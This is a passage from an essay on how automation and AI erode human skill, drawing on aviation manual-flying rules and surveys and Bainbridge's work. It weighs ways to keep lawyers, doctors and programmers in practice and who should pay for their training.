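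OnlineMedEd describes a 2025 historical analysis in the journal *NEJM AI*, which found that every major thinking aid introduced in medicine over more than a century had set off the same debate about lost skill. Even the stethoscope once raised similar worries among doctors. According to OnlineMedEd, the analysis does not dismiss the fear, and argues that the scale and speed of AI raise the stakes. The past false alarms that reassure some people are also weaker evidence than they seem. If teachers responded to the fear by protecting the skill, as they did with arithmetic, the alarm helped prevent harm.

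### Supervising AI as a skill of its own

A more optimistic view is that the next generation will lack the old skill but be better at the new skill of supervising AI. Zuboff expected something similar of mill operators who moved from the plant floor to a screen. Grover wants medical schools to teach and assess this skill explicitly, including how far to trust a system and how to recognise its biases. Grover also wants students to be able to say, "This AI suggestion is plausible but incorrect, and here is why".

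That sentence requires a student to know both how the AI tends to go wrong and enough medicine to give the reason. A newcomer who has used the AI since her first year may well know its typical errors better than her professor does, but she has no such advantage in medicine.

Evidence that early users become better supervisors is thin. In the survey by Xin and colleagues that Ong and colleagues discuss, senior medical students who used AI more later reported greater AI literacy, meaning they felt more able to understand and use it well. But these were self-ratings, and the link was weaker among students with little experience of AI. In the experiments with false suggestions, the least experienced doctors followed them most often, though none of those experiments compared people trained with AI to people trained without it.

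The best support for the optimistic view comes from English primary schools. Children in the Calculator-Aware Number project used calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them mental methods and expected them to decide responsibly when to use a calculator. When Ruthven compared them with other pupils in 1998, they understood arithmetic better, were more fluent, and used calculators less often. Hodgen and colleagues conclude from such work that calculators help most when schools teach them alongside mental and written methods. Schools that volunteer for such a project may have keener teachers, which could explain part of the result. These children also learned to do arithmetic themselves while they learned to supervise the calculator, so their success is no evidence that learning to supervise a tool can replace learning to do the work.

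Knowledge of a particular AI system also goes out of date faster than knowledge of the work. A lawyer who learned in 2024 to look for invented cases in AI drafts may have to look for something else by 2028, but what a lease should contain will have changed much less.

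## What can replace the practice that automation removes?

When automation takes over the work that gave people practice in a skill, an employer who wants to keep that skill has to arrange the practice separately. Aviation regulators require pilots to fly some manoeuvres by hand and encourage them to fly many more, but many airlines discourage this extra hand flying. Similar measures could keep lawyers, doctors and programmers in practice while AI does most of their work. But most of these measures maintain skills that people already have. Someone whose first job is to supervise AI would need a period of manual training beforehand, which costs much more, and an employer may have little reason to pay for it.

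### Bainbridge's remedies

The simplest remedy Bainbridge proposed was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find the idea "laughable", and wrote that they would have to provide simulator practice instead. The kind of simulator needed depends on the skill being practised.

| What the operator has to learn | What is enough |
|---|---|
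| How the process basically behaves | A very simple simulator |
| Fast and accurate reactions | A realistic simulator |
| Recognising a fault after the readings have settled | Still pictures of the control panel, if the operator can afford to wait that long |
| Recognising a fault from the way the readings change | A simulator that runs in time |
| Dealing with an unknown fault | Practice in solving problems, because learning to recognise known faults is not enough |

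Unforeseen faults are the hardest to prepare for because nobody can simulate them. Even when engineers foresee a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave, because the fault has never happened. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies instead of a set response to each fault. An instructor can simulate a rare event without telling trainees what it is, so they have to work it out from what they know about the plant.

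Controlling the real plant also gives the operator a picture of its current state, which he would need if the automation failed later in the same shift. A simulator can improve his control skill and knowledge, but he would still come to the emergency without knowing what the plant had been doing.

### What the rules require of pilots

American airlines may use pilots only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the same type of aircraft or in a suitable simulator, according to *Pilot qualification* in the online US federal regulations (eCFR). *Comparing Currency*, an article in *Flying* magazine, explains that pilots who fall short have to fly under the supervision of a check pilot, who tests them on an engine failure during take-off and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits.

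The rule sets no minimum amount of hand flying. In a survey for *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a report by the airlines' trade association IATA, one pilot wrote that crews at his airline always used the autopilot from 200 feet after take-off to 500 feet before landing. If the aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute and descends at 700, a pilot flies it by hand in the air for about 50 seconds per flight. Three such flights would satisfy the rule with about two and a half minutes of practice in three months.

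The eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* is a little stricter for captains on commuter and charter flights, who must make their three take-offs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

Another rule in the eCFR also requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator every 24 months. They fly without reliable airspeed readings, fly an instrument departure and arrival, and recover from a full stall and from upsets, in which the aircraft has pitched or rolled far outside its normal range. The crew of Air France 447 faced both false airspeed readings and a stall.

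Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with this rule, which also added two hours of classroom training to pilots' initial course and 30 minutes to their regular retraining, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Before then, many simulators lacked the data to reproduce a full stall or an upset, the foundation reports. Bainbridge had described this difficulty in 1983, noting that a simulator can reproduce only behaviour that engineers have measured or worked out.

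Apart from take-offs and landings, pilots need to practise manual flying only once a year, at their annual check, according to Leonidov. He adds that examiners usually include the hand flying in a longer exercise instead of grading it separately.

### Encouragement without obligation

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, has encouraged more hand flying than its rules require. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), it reported an increase in manual handling errors and asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload is low.

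The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes much further, encouraging pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The FAA treats thinking and communicating as part of manual flying, along with moving the controls. It also reports that accident and incident records link manual flying errors during abnormal events to weak cognitive skills, which agrees with the 747 experiment.

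The guidance also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that the exercises may not show how well they would fly in other situations. It suggests surprising them, for example with a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. This is close to Bainbridge's idea of simulating events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not.

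The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for them. This is sensible, because a quota could push a tired pilot to fly by hand in bad weather. But without a quota, and because none of this guidance is binding, a pilot whose airline restricts manual flying has no minimum to appeal to.

European regulators are more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency encourages manual practice but objects that the American guidance suggests pilots could fly manually for much of a normal flight. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, and to use flight data to check whether hand flying makes their flights less precise. It judged that the problem did not justify a binding directive. RASG-PA, a regional safety group in the Americas,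 also recommended practice in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), after similar work in Brazil.

### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

IATA sent its questionnaire to more than 8,000 people in aviation, and 5,650 pilots responded, though many skipped some questions. Only 36% of 5,241 pilots said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. The figure was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. The worldwide figure of 36% is not very meaningful, because about a quarter of the respondents who gave a region came from the Middle East and North Africa and only 4% from North America.

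Of the 3,113 pilots who answered, 53% said they flew none of their approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, which is the most demanding kind of hand flying. Only 19% said they never flew an approach with just the autopilot off. Following the flight director gives a pilot practice in moving the controls but little in working out where the aircraft should go, which is roughly what the 747 pilots had trouble with.

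When pilots in the IATA survey ranked the causes of declining manual skill, 35% put airline policy first and 23% put lack of practice. (The report prints the first figure as 5.25%, but its own count is 1,129 of 3,203 answers.) These are opinions, and the two causes overlap, since a restrictive policy is one reason pilots lack practice.

Some pilots also feared being punished. Pilots flying by hand are more likely to exceed the limits that airlines check for in flight recordings. One respondent wrote that "FDM [flight-data monitoring] is used to punish pilots", and another mentioned the stress of being called into the office and getting a warning letter. IATA took these reasons from written comments and did not count how many pilots shared them.

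Of 3,452 pilots, 37% had at some point been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. The reasons pilots gave included fatigue, low visibility and busy airspace, which often justify leaving it on, so the 37% shouldn't be read as the share who lacked confidence or feared their managers.

Pilots get the least practice flying by hand at high altitude. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots reported recent experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude, where airspace rules often require the autopilot. Simulators could make up for this, but just 542 of 3,058 pilots said their manual training covered the cruise. Leonidov counted 73 cases of loss of control between 2010 and 2024, 18 of them in cruise or at high altitude. In 12 of those 18, reports mentioned weak manual skill, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. Practice might have helped in some of these cases, but the count does not separate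 the three problems.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a newer survey, in which the training company IDT questioned heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines (the article also gives the number as 22). About 30% admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand, and 17% trained manual flying only in simulators. Most favoured practice on ordinary flights.

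Comments in this survey again mentioned fear of flight-data monitoring. One respondent wrote that less experienced pilots tend to practise less than experienced ones, which Todd and Thomas had also found in Australia. Sunjoo Advani, IDT's president, suggested clearer policies and better cooperation between airlines' safety and training departments. The sample is small, and managers may describe their own airlines favourably. All the European respondents said they knew how well their pilots flew by hand, but Advani questioned this answer.

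### Does more practice restore skill?

The bulletins are based on the assumption that more practice would make pilots better at taking over, but the evidence for this is thin. Studies of recent flying (Ebbatson; Haslbeck and Hörmann) and of refreshers (Frank and Kluge) make it likely that practice helps, but an airline can't use them to work out how much practice its pilots need. Leonidov proposes a full training programme, but he based its schedule on his model of forgetting, not on a comparison of pilots.

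Practice may also fail to carry over to a real emergency. The 747 pilots who had trained with puzzling instrument readings handled instrument failures no better than the others. Advani argues that simulators are forgiving and lack the fatigue, changing weather and surprise of real flights, and that pilots gain confidence mainly in the aircraft. He told of a senior examiner who struggled even to fly straight and level after switching off the automation. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that regular contact with simulators does not guarantee manual flying skill.

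### Practice for people who work with AI

Employers could copy aviation's measures in several ways. The table gives a rough judgement of which of Bainbridge's three skills each one exercises. For an office worker, control skill means being able to produce the work fluently.

| Measure | Control skill | Knowledge of the work | Picture of the current case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing some work without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
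| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Looking for planted errors | No | Partly | Partly |
| Working on simulated cases | Yes, if the person produces the work | Yes | No |
| Using AI as a coach | Yes, if the person still does the work | Yes | Yes, on real cases |

Working without AI for part of the week is the closest equivalent to Bainbridge's period of hands-on control. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, an interview in the Association of American Medical Colleges' AAMCNews, Robert Wachter, who chairs the medical department at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests periodically switching off doctors' AI tools. He also recalls that typing his own notes sometimes reminded him of a question he had forgotten to ask. A doctor who has AI write the notes saves time but doesn't get that reminder.

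The cost is easy to estimate:

share of output lost = share of time without AI × (1 − speed by hand / speed with AI)

In the legal department described earlier, a lawyer could draft five contracts a week by hand or approve 20 with AI. If she worked by hand one day a week, her output would fall by 20% × (1 − 5/20) = 15%. If she did so one day a month, it would fall by about 4%. Faster AI would increase the percentage lost, but never above the share of time she spent working by hand.

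The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doing some work unaided may not be enough to maintain performance. If AI caused the drop in detection, the examinations doctors still performed without it did not protect their skill or attention. But these were ordinary appointments, not training sessions in which someone told the doctors what they had missed.

An employer could also ask people to answer before they see what the AI suggests. Wachter proposes that medical AI should sometimes ask for the doctor's opinion first. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. This gives the proposal some support, but it doesn't show that answering first preserves skill over several years.

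Answering before seeing the AI's output takes longer in some jobs than in others. A lawyer can list the clauses she expects in a lease in five minutes, without drafting it. A radiologist has to read the whole scan, so the AI saves her no time on that case. Either could type a careless answer just to get past the screen. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in operators' logs. Comparing the answers with the final result would make carelessness easier to detect.

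Planted errors give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare. Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was fake. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 documents a day and one in 100 contains an error. She would see one real error in a five-day week, and planting one error a day would raise the total to six. After a year, the employer could also estimate her catch rate for planted errors to within about six percentage points.

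Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. For a reviewer who trusts AI too much, some distrust might be useful. But five out of six errors she found would be planted as tests, and she might start to treat the real one as another test. Employers can reduce the loss of trust by saying openly that some errors are planted. They can make her less likely to dismiss a real error by requiring her to handle every error as real until the software shows that it was planted.

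Feedback may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fix more silent defects. But planted errors would mainly train people to find the kinds of mistake their employer had thought of, and would not maintain a programmer's ability to write the program.

Simulated cases can be much cheaper in an office than in aviation. A law firm can give a junior lawyer the facts of an old dispute, let her draft the contract that might have prevented it, then show her what went wrong. A software company can break a copy of its service and ask an engineer to repair it without AI. Bainbridge's point about matching the simulator to the skill still applies. A folder of faulty contracts works like still pictures of a control panel, but an engineer who has to follow a failure as it spreads needs a running system.

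People probably need to do the work in these exercises, not just read about it. Rehearsing the steps on a computer did not help Frank and Kluge's students when the right steps depended on the temperature. In an office, the main expense would be staff time, including that of an experienced colleague to prepare the cases and discuss the results.

AI can also coach people who do the work themselves. Wachter would prefer tools that first require a trainee's own answer and then criticise it. The trials of hints and explanations are fairly encouraging, at least over a few hours. Wachter also suggests recording a student's interview with a patient, with the patient's permission, and having AI comment on it. He usually has no time to watch these interviews, so he judges them by how the student presents the case afterwards. AI would then give students more feedback while leaving all the work to them.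 These ideas are Wachter's opinion, and he reports no trial of them.

The pilots' experience suggests that permission to practise is not enough, whatever method an employer chooses. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer wanted staff to double their completed code changes. A programmer there who spent Friday writing code by hand would look slow in the figures, just as a pilot who flies by hand risks an unfavourable record in the flight data. The employer could leave practice days out of the figures. IATA similarly recommends that airlines monitor manual flying without punishing pilots for what the monitoring shows.

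Leaving practice up to each person is also risky. Wachter mentions a student who planned to become "an AI vegan", but he doesn't think medical schools can depend on such students. The people who most need practice may be the slowest without AI and so the most tempted to use it.

### A first period of manual work

A day of drafting without automation helps an experienced lawyer remember how to draft, but a recruit who has never drafted would get stuck or produce something poor without knowing why. Planting errors for her to find has the same limitation, because she can't recognise a missing clause if she never learned that the contract needs one. Simulated cases and coaching can teach a beginner, but only if she gets far more of them than a refresher provides.

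Wachter thinks trainees should learn to write a patient's notes before they use AI to write them, and to work out possible diagnoses before AI suggests any. Teachers would test what trainees can do alone and then gradually let them use AI. He believes professionals need to be reasonably good at a skill to work well with AI, though the experiments on how people judge AI's work haven't yet established this.

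Teaching a recruit to work by hand reduces output much more than keeping an experienced lawyer in practice. Suppose again that a lawyer produces a quarter as much by hand as with AI. An experienced lawyer who works without AI one day a month loses four and a half days' output over six months. A recruit who works by hand for her first six months loses four and a half months' output, and a senior colleague also spends an hour a day teaching her.

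| | Days worked by hand | Output lost, in days of AI-assisted work | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher for an experienced lawyer | 12 a year | 9 a year | None |
| First manual period for a recruit | 120 | 90 | 15 days |

The recruit loses 105 days to training, about as many as nearly 12 years of refreshers would take. The estimate assumes that she could otherwise have supervised AI at full speed from her first day, which overstates the loss. It also assumes that a beginner drafts as fast as an experienced lawyer, which understates it.

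Employers could spend less time on the first period. If people learn fastest at the beginning, three months might give the recruit much more than half the benefit of six. AI coaching could replace some of the senior lawyer's teaching, though this teaching takes up only 15 of the 105 days. Employers could also teach fewer skills by hand. Wachter doubts that medical students still need to memorise the Krebs cycle (a series of chemical reactions in cells) or the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs, but he would keep diagnosis, "at least for now".

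### Who pays for it?

Airlines cannot hire a pilot who never learned to fly by hand, because no regulator would license one. Every airline faces this requirement, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training. In a profession without such a rule, a firm that pays for six months of manual training has higher costs than a firm that starts its recruits on AI immediately. The second firm can use some of its savings to hire the people the first has trained.

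Clients who know that AI can draft a lease in minutes may not want to pay for a beginner to spend eight hours on it either. Recruits could pay for the practice themselves, through a lower salary or a longer course, as many student pilots pay for flight school. But a young lawyer might never need the skill she paid for, and people without savings would find the training hardest to afford.

The benefit of training may also go to someone other than the employer. Suppose a firm trains ten recruits at a total cost of $1.05 million, valuing each lost day at $1,000. If the AI failed badly, having people who can take over would prevent a loss of $5 million. The training is worth its cost if the chance of such a failure while the recruits work there is above 21%. But if customers would bear three quarters of the loss, the training saves the firm only $1.25 million, and it pays for itself only if the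 chance is above 84%. If the chance is between 21% and 84%, the firm would save money by skipping the training, even though the training is worth its cost to the firm and its customers combined.

If doing the work makes people better at checking it, firms would benefit every day from fewer mistakes and might pay for manual training without being required to. If reviewers can learn just as well by reviewing, manual training mainly helps during rare failures, and somebody outside the firm probably has to demand it. A licensing body could test candidates without AI, or an insurer could charge less to firms that hold regular drills. Governments could also share the cost. In the United States, the public Medicare programme already helps hospitals pay for training junior doctors, and it could make unaided practice a condition of that funding.

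Waiting could make the training more expensive. A law firm that introduces an initial period of manual work now can ask its senior lawyers to do the teaching. If the firm waits until they have retired, it will have to train or hire teachers first.
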